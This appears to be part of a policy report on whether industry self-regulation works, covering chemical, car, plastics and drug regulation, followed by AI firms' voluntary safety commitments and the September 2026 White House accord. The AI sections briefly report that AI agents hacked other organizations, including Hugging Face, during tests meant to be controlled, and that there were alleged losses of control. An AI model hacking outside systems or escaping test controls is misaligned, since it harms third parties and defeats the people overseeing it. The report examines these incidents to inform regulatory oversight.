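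The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. A company could satisfy the pollution code by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". During the period researchers first studied, the association expelled no members for falling short.

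King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large and well-known companies. Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.

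King and Lenox are cautious about that last result because it stops being statistically significant when they control for fixed differences between companies, partly because this method uses only data from the few companies that joined or left after the program began. They are more confident that membership didn't help. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period, so a typical member could truthfully report great progress even if the program contributed nothing to it.

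Later work found a worse effect on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, they relied on factors that predict membership but shouldn't otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to nearly four years of average reductions.

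The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimates that membership prevents about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. This assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies join, which is questionable, since a company under pressure over pollution might also replace old equipment. Matching members with similar nonmembers gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though members may differ from nonmembers in ways that nobody measured. Still, both methods suggest that the program made accidents less common.

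A likely reason a program would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while somewhat higher emissions mostly harm strangers who may never find out. King and Lenox argue that the companies joined together to protect the industry's reputation, and that pollution hurt them only if it affected that reputation. There is some evidence that the companies succeeded. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

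In 2005, the program began requiring members to get outside certification, which critics had long recommended. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with nonmembers at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement, but it gives little support to the idea that adding an outside certifier is enough to make a voluntary program work.

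The industry's own figures look much better. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports that in 2024 its members' worker safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. This comparison is unadjusted, and members tend to be large companies, which might have had safer workplaces anyway.

Research on other voluntary pollution programs is also divided. Some researchers find them quite effective, while others find them useless or even counterproductive (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Voluntary programs without sanctions seem to help sometimes, most plausibly where the company itself suffers from the harm, but joining one seems to be poor evidence of good behavior. Programs backed by sanctions probably do better, though the evidence is thinner than their advocates tend to suggest. The usual example, the nuclear industry's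 safety institute, is a single case with no comparison group.

### The inspector's manner

None of the studies so far can show whether a friendly inspector gets better results than a stern one. California randomized the visits but not the inspectors' behavior. Yet this question matters most for Braithwaite's theory. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that the enforcement pyramid is supposed to make compliance cheaper than violation and also to preserve people's sense that they ought to obey, because punishment seems more legitimate when the regulator has tried talking first.

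To separate this effect from fear of penalties, researchers would need to find companies that were treated differently for similar offenses. They would also need to measure what managers thought of the regulator, since a company that complies out of fear can look exactly like one that complies out of duty. Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen addressed this problem in a 2009 empirical test of the theory. Surveys are a natural way to measure managers' opinions, but a manager who has just been fined may call the regulator unfair for that reason alone.

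*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) comes closest among American field studies to providing evidence on regulators' manner. It examined industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the EPA that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

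This is some evidence for inspecting often and threatening seldom, but the threats were not assigned at random. A facility that volunteers before anyone threatens it may be more conscientious than one that waits, in which case the lack of a threat didn't cause the better behavior. The finding about poor compliers is easier to use, because a regulator can look up a company's record before deciding whether to trust its promise.

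### How far the results carry to frontier AI

Nobody could repeat these studies on frontier developers. The standard formula for the size of an experiment shows why. Suppose that a regulator inspects half of an industry and leaves the other half alone, and that incidents happen independently of each other. Let r be the incident rate in the inspected half divided by the rate in the uninspected half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the uninspected half must have about

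7.84 × (1 + r)/(1 − r)²

incidents. For a 9% reduction like California's, r is 0.91, and the answer is about 1,850 incidents. Even if inspections cut the rate in half, the study would need about 47. A handful of AI developers couldn't produce that many catastrophes without making the experiment pointless.

A regulator could count near misses instead, such as the losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. But a developer under close scrutiny may record more incidents because it is looking harder, and so appear to be getting worse. King and Lenox had a similar concern about Responsible Care, whose members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately. It's also unclear how much small failures reveal about large ones. Elliott (2007) says that researchers studying chemical plants need to separate a safety system's effects on everyday events from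 its effects, if any, on catastrophic failures.

There would be no clean comparison group either. Johnson found that publicity about one workplace changed the behavior of its neighbors, and every frontier developer would hear within hours if a government punished one of them. This would make the effect of a penalty harder to study, but it also means that a single penalty could influence the whole industry. Its influence would depend on who reacted to the news. OSHA's press releases seem to have worked through employees who were themselves in danger. AI engineers have plenty of bargaining power, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outside the company.

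The Gujarat result applies to frontier AI in a modified form. A government can inspect every frontier developer instead of choosing among 960 plants, but its inspectors must decide which of a vast number of logs, test results and model versions to examine at each one. Inspectors who can follow their suspicions will probably find more than those working through a fixed list, provided they know enough to have good suspicions.

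The chemical studies suggest that developers in voluntary programs will work hardest on failures that embarrass or injure them, and less hard on harms that outsiders can't trace to a particular company. King and Lenox suggest several reasons why the nuclear institute did better than Responsible Care: it had fewer members, government regulation had reduced competition between them, and a powerful agency backed it. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and their American and British testers have no power to shut them down.

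## Adversarial regulation of cars, chemicals and medicines

Field studies can compare one factory with another, but rules that cover a whole industry usually leave no exempt part for comparison, so the evidence has to come from history. In the 1960s and 1970s, American regulators imposed strict rules on carmakers, plastics manufacturers and drug companies, often against fierce opposition. The carmakers blocked many of the rules in court, the plastics manufacturers lost their case and complied within 18 months, and the drug companies had to accept that no drug could be sold until the government approved it.

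### Carmakers in court

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The agency it created, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could set safety standards for every new car. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) explains that Congress wanted the agency to force technology, that is, to make companies develop safety features they wouldn't otherwise have built. Safety was to matter more than cost. But each standard also had to be practicable and "objective", and companies could challenge it in court before anyone had tried to comply.

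The agency's most ambitious rule required passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers sued, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down most of the rule. It held that the crash test wasn't objective because two dummies built to the same specification could behave differently in the same crash. One judge disagreed in a separate opinion and would have upheld the standard. NHTSA later explained in a letter that the court had ordered it to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy.

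The ruling left only one device, an ignition interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in it had buckled up. Carmakers installed it in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned them, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its standards in its first decade, according to Mashaw and Harfst. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was feasible. The agency couldn't supply it, because the standard was meant to require something that few cars had yet, and carmakers had no reason to try it while they were suing. Delay itself was also useful to carmakers. A safety advocate told Congress that, according to an industry executive, companies fought even minor proposals because regulators tied up in small things "never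 get to the big ones".

The courts were much more willing to uphold recalls. To order one, the agency had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It didn't have to show what caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974 by requiring free repairs and doubling the fines. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, while the agency largely stopped working on new standards.

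Mashaw and Harfst think this was a bad trade for safety. A 2008 survey of crashes attributed about 95% to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4% to vehicle failure. A good standard can save a driver who makes a mistake, whereas a recall only fixes the car. They cite one statistical study showing that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about 10%, but they consider the overall benefits of recalls unproven.

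Litigation could also save a rule. The Reagan administration dropped the passive-restraint requirement in 1981. Carmakers had planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, and NHTSA decided that the benefits no longer justified a cost of about $1 billion. State Farm, an insurer that would have to pay for the resulting injuries, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, since it needed adequate reasons for revoking a standard just as it did for issuing one. The agency hadn't properly considered requiring airbags instead of allowing detachable belts.

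The government then adopted a new rule, described in a Department of Justice brief, that phased in passive restraints over four years. The phase-in began in September 1986, about 14 years after the Chrysler decision. Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may well have led to deaths.

Around 2000, NHTSA began issuing more standards again, but these mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control. Carmakers therefore had little reason to sue. The only rulemaking case the agency lost in these years was brought by people who thought a standard was too weak. NHTSA also came to rely on voluntary agreements and crash-test ratings for car buyers.

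Cary Coglianese, the legal scholar who had studied how often people sued over environmental rules, told a Senate subcommittee that the supposed slowdown in rulemaking and surge in recalls didn't hold up against the data. Other researchers have studied many agencies and found little sign of a general slowdown. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules or lawsuits misses what the rules contain. Their objection seems right for cars, where an agency can issue many rules and win every lawsuit by requiring only what the industry already does.

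### What made cars safer

Cars did become far safer. Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety features saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Kahane worked backward from actual deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with airbags and modern steering columns. Airbags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without them about 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut it by 42%, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. If the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died.

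This method, applied to the whole country, suggests that vehicle safety features prevented 56% of potential deaths in 2012, up from 0.4% in 1960. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell from 28,183 to 21,696 over the period. Without the safety features and greater seat belt use, deaths would have risen to about 49,000, mostly because Americans were driving more. The estimate leaves out better roads, better medical care and campaigns against drunk driving, so it doesn't fully explain why deaths fell.

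Seat belts saved 15,485 of the 27,621 lives that Kahane credits to safety features in 2012, compared with 2,930 for frontal airbags. The number of lives saved each year rose fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to 11,292, as states began requiring people to buckle up. Those laws regulated drivers, who had long had belts in their cars but often didn't wear them.

The fight with carmakers helped to produce the seat belt laws. Under the rule that followed the State Farm decision, the government would drop the passive-restraint requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. Carmakers therefore lobbied the states to pass them. Many states did, but not enough of their laws qualified, so the requirement remained in place.

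Regulation also did not cause all the improvement in the cars themselves. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, and puts the total benefits at $17.3 trillion. But the agency's own study of those benefits, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), assigns 37% of the $17.3 trillion to features manufacturers installed voluntarily. It attributes the other 63%, about $10.9 trillion, to the requirements, at a cost of $586 billion.

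Even that split is uncertain. If Mashaw and Harfst are right that the later rules required technologies that would have spread anyway, 63% is too high. But a company may install a feature early because it expects a rule, in which case the law deserves some credit for the voluntary share. The benefits are so much larger than the costs that the standards would look worthwhile even if their true share were far below 63%. The standards might have achieved more if NHTSA had won more of its early cases.

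### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1972, American manufacturers signed an agreement with European companies to keep new animal research on its dangers confidential. The following January, a US government research institute demanded all information about the hazard. The European Environment Agency's *Vinyl chloride* notes that this put the American companies in a difficult position, because they had to comply but had promised secrecy. The danger became widely known a year later, when the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer.

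OSHA acted quickly, and in October 1974 it cut the legal limit on workers' average exposure to vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million to 1. Industry representatives said this was impossible, and OSHA's own consultant agreed. One industry statement called any limit below 50 parts per million uneconomic. The statement appears in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, an advocacy group's collection of mistaken forecasts.

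The main companies fully complied with OSHA's vinyl chloride limit within about 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that they spent $228 million to $278 million, compared with the roughly $1 billion OSHA's consultant had predicted. They fixed leaks and improved ventilation, as expected, but within a year they also had a new process for stripping leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic, which made production safer and more efficient. Industry challenged the limit in court and lost. The judges accepted that OSHA could require controls that weren't yet in commercial use if it had enough evidence that they were feasible.

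*Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980* (Heckman, 1981), a Washington lawyer's history of the same events, presents them as an example of responsible industry achievement. The companies' engineers did solve the problem, which partly supports this view, but they did so after the government had rejected the companies' claim that no solution existed.

Industry forecasts are not always four times too high. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that OSHA's methods have changed since 1974 and that outsiders now have more chance to challenge its estimates. Still, in 1978 OSHA expected its cotton dust standard to cost textile manufacturers $280 million a year, and the actual cost was about $83 million. Foreign competition was already pushing manufacturers to replace old machinery, and the new machines happened to produce less dust. The share of workers with crippling lung disease fell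 from 20% to about 1%.

The lead standard, also from 1978, went badly. OSHA cut the limit on lead in the air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50 and gave the smelters that recycle scrap lead five years to rebuild their plants. It expected new smelting technologies to be ready in time, but they weren't, and the one American smelter that used the most promising process went bankrupt. By 1994, most of these plants still exceeded even the old limit. They relied instead on respirators and protective clothing, which reduced the lead in workers' blood, but the rule's first requirement was to reduce lead in the air.

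A strict limit seems to work best when companies can meet it in ways that also help their business. Vinyl chloride that leaks out of a reactor is lost product, and modern textile machinery runs faster, but the scrap smelters would have had to rebuild for little commercial return. OSHA could not have been sure of any of this in advance, so it was partly lucky with vinyl chloride.

### The same hazards abroad

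Britain, France, West Germany and Japan controlled vinyl chloride with much less conflict than the United States did. Officials in those four countries worked out controls with the companies, usually in private, and exposures fell there too. *Loading the Dice* (1985), a comparison of the five countries by the business scholar Joseph Badaracco, attributes the difference less to national character than to how each government organized the decision. Cooperation is likely when a government invites a few established representatives who will have to deal with each other again. In the American system, several agencies shared responsibility for vinyl chloride, and anyone who disliked the result could sue.

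The foreign limits tended to be looser on paper. The European Community's 1978 directive allowed 3 parts per million, averaged over a year, while the American limit was 1, averaged over an eight-hour shift. It's also hard to treat the five countries as separate experiments, because PVC is an international business. Once American companies had shown that very low exposures were affordable, no European manufacturer could credibly claim otherwise. Cooperative regulators abroad may therefore have benefited from adversarial regulation in the United States.

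Steven Kelman's *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981) compared OSHA with its Swedish counterpart and found that they made similarly protective decisions, although the Swedish agency reached its decisions by agreement with employers and unions while OSHA ended up in court. Kelman thought this was because officials in both countries cared about protecting workers. Some people doubt that the decisions were so similar, or that OSHA was free enough of political pressure for its officials' values to matter that much.

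The political scientist David Vogel concluded in *National Styles of Business Regulation* (2003, first published in 1986) that Britain and the United States made roughly comparable progress on pollution, although British inspectors negotiated with companies and rarely prosecuted, while American regulators wrote detailed rules and went to court. Vogel has also argued that American companies defer less to government than British companies do and are more willing to fight it in court. If so, an American agency that copied the British style might not get the same results.

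Kagan's term for the American style, adversarial legalism, puts these findings into a wider scheme. Kagan and Axelrad, in *Regulatory Encounters*, sort ways of carrying out policy by how formal they are and by who controls them:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials in control** | Expert or political judgment | Bureaucratic legalism: a central agency applies uniform rules |
| **Opposing parties in control** | Negotiation and mediation | Adversarial legalism: the parties and their lawyers contest the rules |

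Kagan traces the American style to a public that wanted government to do more but trusted neither government nor business. Congress gave agencies large new powers, but limited those powers with detailed statutes and allowed companies and activists to sue. The style is slow and expensive and makes the law hard to predict, but it also lets outsiders uncover evidence of negligence and challenge officials who have become too close to an industry.

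*Regulatory Encounters* contains ten case studies, most of which follow a single multinational company's dealings with regulators in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. The American rules were usually more detailed, more punitive and more costly to deal with, but in most cases they didn't make the companies protect the public demonstrably better. The exceptions included a waste company that had to install thicker liners under its landfills in California and Pennsylvania than under its British one.

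The evidence covers only ten cases, and the researchers chose companies partly through personal contacts. Some companies suggested the subject to study, which may have favored areas where American regulation annoyed them most. The companies were also large, and large companies tend to value a reputation for obeying the law, so the findings may not apply to small ones. Kagan cites a study in which Japanese carmakers' own assembly plants in Japan had better safety records than comparable plants in the United States, although Japanese inspectors issued far fewer fines. Among small parts suppliers, the Japanese firms had worse records than the American ones.

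Less adversarial systems look worse in the case of asbestos. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch workers suffered asbestos-related diseases at five to ten times the American rate, yet they filed fewer than ten lawsuits between 1981 and 1991, compared with about 200,000 American claims by 1992. A public fund compensated sick Dutch workers instead, which was much cheaper than litigation but can't have deterred employers much.

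Kagan and Axelrad found the least adversarial legalism in American programs run centrally from Washington. Companies seeking a license for genetically engineered biological medicines thought the American system was as efficient as the European one, or better in some ways. The American system is also strict, since a company cannot sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

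### Medicines

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women in Europe took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly told the company that wanted to sell it in the United States that its evidence of safety was inadequate. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale unless the agency objected within a fixed period, so Kelsey had to keep objecting.

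In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The second requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective and which the old law had narrowly kept off the US market. Reformers already wanted that requirement, and the thalidomide scandal gave them the votes to pass it.

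The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used pre-1962 data to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and he attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law. He estimated that the law's benefits were small, because patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before it, and that the loss of useful drugs was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on spending on medicines. Around the same time, others complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for medicines that British patients already had.

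Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in Britain, which had no such law at the time. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law slowed innovation, but less than Peltzman claimed. The FDA also had outside experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the market before 1962 wasted little. Peltzman's basic worry still holds, though. An agency that wants to avoid blame will tend to be too slow, because people who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to see than people harmed by a bad one.

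Congress responded to the delays in 1992 by having companies pay fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deadlines, at first 12 months for most standard applications and six for urgent ones. The typical review of a standard drug fell from about two years to a little over one. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, but they now had a say in how fast the agency worked, because the FDA negotiates the program with them every five years.

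*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before its review deadlines. Those drugs were more likely than others to be taken off the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers published corrections but stood by their main conclusion. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers with a few weeks left probably settle questions quickly that they would otherwise have investigated further.

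The fees themselves may be harmless or even helpful, since they pay for reviewers. The harm seems to have come from a fixed deadline that applied no matter how many questions remained.

### When arm's-length rules worked

The successful rules dealt with measurable harms. An inspector can sample the air in a factory, and NHTSA can count deaths on the road. Officials could therefore check whether companies had complied and, years later, whether compliance had helped. Because of these measurements, exaggerated forecasts could also damage an industry's reputation. A limit on vinyl chloride would have been much harder to defend if nobody had been able to link a rare cancer to particular jobs.

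Regulators also needed a reliable test. NHTSA lost in court in 1972 because its crash-test dummy gave inconsistent results, even though everyone agreed that crashes killed people. Tests of frontier AI models are similar in some ways. If two evaluators can get different answers about the same model by wording their questions differently, a developer facing a penalty would have a strong argument in court. A regulator that expects to be sued should probably spend heavily on test methods before it writes the rule. NHTSA did this work only after losing, which delayed its rule for years.

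Finally, the agency had to win in court, which depended partly on what evidence the judges required. OSHA and NHTSA both demanded technology that hardly anyone was using. OSHA won on vinyl chloride because the judges accepted a reasoned forecast of what companies could achieve, while the judges in NHTSA's cases wanted proof from actual use on the road.

The FDA had the strongest legal position, since the company has to supply the proof. This also gives the company less reason to delay. A carmaker could go on selling cars as before while it kept a standard tied up in court, whereas a drug company that drags out a review earns nothing from the drug in the meantime and uses up its patent. Drug companies therefore have reason to answer the FDA's questions quickly and stay on civil terms with its reviewers, which may be why such a strict system produces so little litigation. The same arrangement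 makes an agency's own delays much more harmful, because they keep good products off the market along with bad ones.

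## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't have to prove to an American regulator that their products are safe before release, so the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. These are public promises that no statute requires a company to make. Leading developers made such commitments to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026.

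### What could make a company keep its word

The usual argument for trusting voluntary safety commitments is that breaking them costs money. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, says that companies releasing unsafe AI risk lawsuits, lost customers, collapsing trust and an investor backlash. Companies also fear new legislation, and breaking a public promise can violate consumer protection law. But these pressures all work only if someone finds out that the company broke its promise.

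Customers can tell whether a model is useful, and sometimes whether it lies to them, but not whether its developer monitored it properly during training, and they may not suffer if the developer didn't. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and OpenAI's own customers could carry on as before. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similarly weak incentive to cut emissions that mostly harmed strangers. Investors have mixed incentives because a scandal or a late product may lower the value of their shares, and the late product is easier to notice.

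Concern for reputation may influence AI companies most when insiders speak publicly. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 and posted a warning about AI that caused widespread public alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a call to slow the development of new models until safeguards caught up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed, though such statements are easy to make.

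The threat of legislation gives companies a stronger reason to act. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves partly to stave off government intervention, and that the threat of regulation recedes when they do it well. The threat may also recede when companies only appear to govern themselves well, leaving them less reason to keep their promises. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that some members of Congress have proposed mandatory safeguards, while House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments instead.

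Consumer law is the only one of these pressures with a formal penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, even about a voluntary promise. In 2011, it charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order that settled the case. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It has subpoenaed marketing materials and documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. As of October 1, it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

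A deception case is much easier to bring if the company made a definite claim that turned out to be false. This gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises vague.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments drawn up with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies hadn't explained how they would decide whether to release a model, or whether to let the public download its weights.

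The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, so outside researchers tried to measure it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point if those documents showed that it had taken the action in question. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

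The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
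| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI on major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir, a data analysis company, no points for weight security in the text but full marks in a table. The figure in the first row is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%.

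A company can score low without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might reasonably keep secret how it guards its weights, but it has no good reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, which works only if people know about it. The 34% for such rewards is therefore stronger evidence of broken promises than the lower figure for weight security.

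The scoring was also lenient in places. The companies had promised to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that contradicted them.

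The results are consistent with companies doing what already suits them. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through their testing agreements with the body now known as CAISI. Nobody knows how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but they were also among the largest AI developers and had the most to publish.

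A high score did not guarantee safe conduct later, either. OpenAI had the best record of the signatories, but its agents attacked Hugging Face about a year and a half after the scoring period ended.

### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework that set out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what it will do if it finds them, and how much risk is intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The number of signatories later rose to 20, and their frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

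By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause. The criteria were stricter than the commitments the companies had signed, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. Several signatories published no framework at all, which is a clearer breach.

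A company can publish a safety framework that requires very little of it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticizes Meta for counting a model as too risky only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and has all the capabilities needed to cause one. A model that helped with one crucial step toward a biological weapon might not count as too risky.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, defends publishing vague frameworks early. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he thinks companies should start with rough commitments and keep improving them as they notice problems, much as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they have left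 open.

Companies did revise their frameworks, but some of the most important changes loosened them:

- **April 2025.** OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.
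- **February 2026.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised since 2023 to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3 dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Companies have also failed to keep promises that they left unchanged. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, despite its commitment to report this information publicly. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses this example to argue that the public can't verify compliance when a developer reports mainly to its internal councils.

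Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss, because a developer that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise in advance. But both revisions responded to what competitors might do, not to new evidence that the models were safer. Karnofsky's approach works if companies revise their commitments because they have learned something about the risks, but much less well if they are responding to competition.

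### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other organizations during tests that should have been controlled. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's current term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

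The accord is less than 400 words long and describes four layers of controls and audits. At first it had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House published the dates in the table below on December 3, after officials met with the signatories.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
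| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | The companies "aim" to hold a review meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor, which is a problem in any system where companies choose their own, and companies don't have to publish what the auditor finds.

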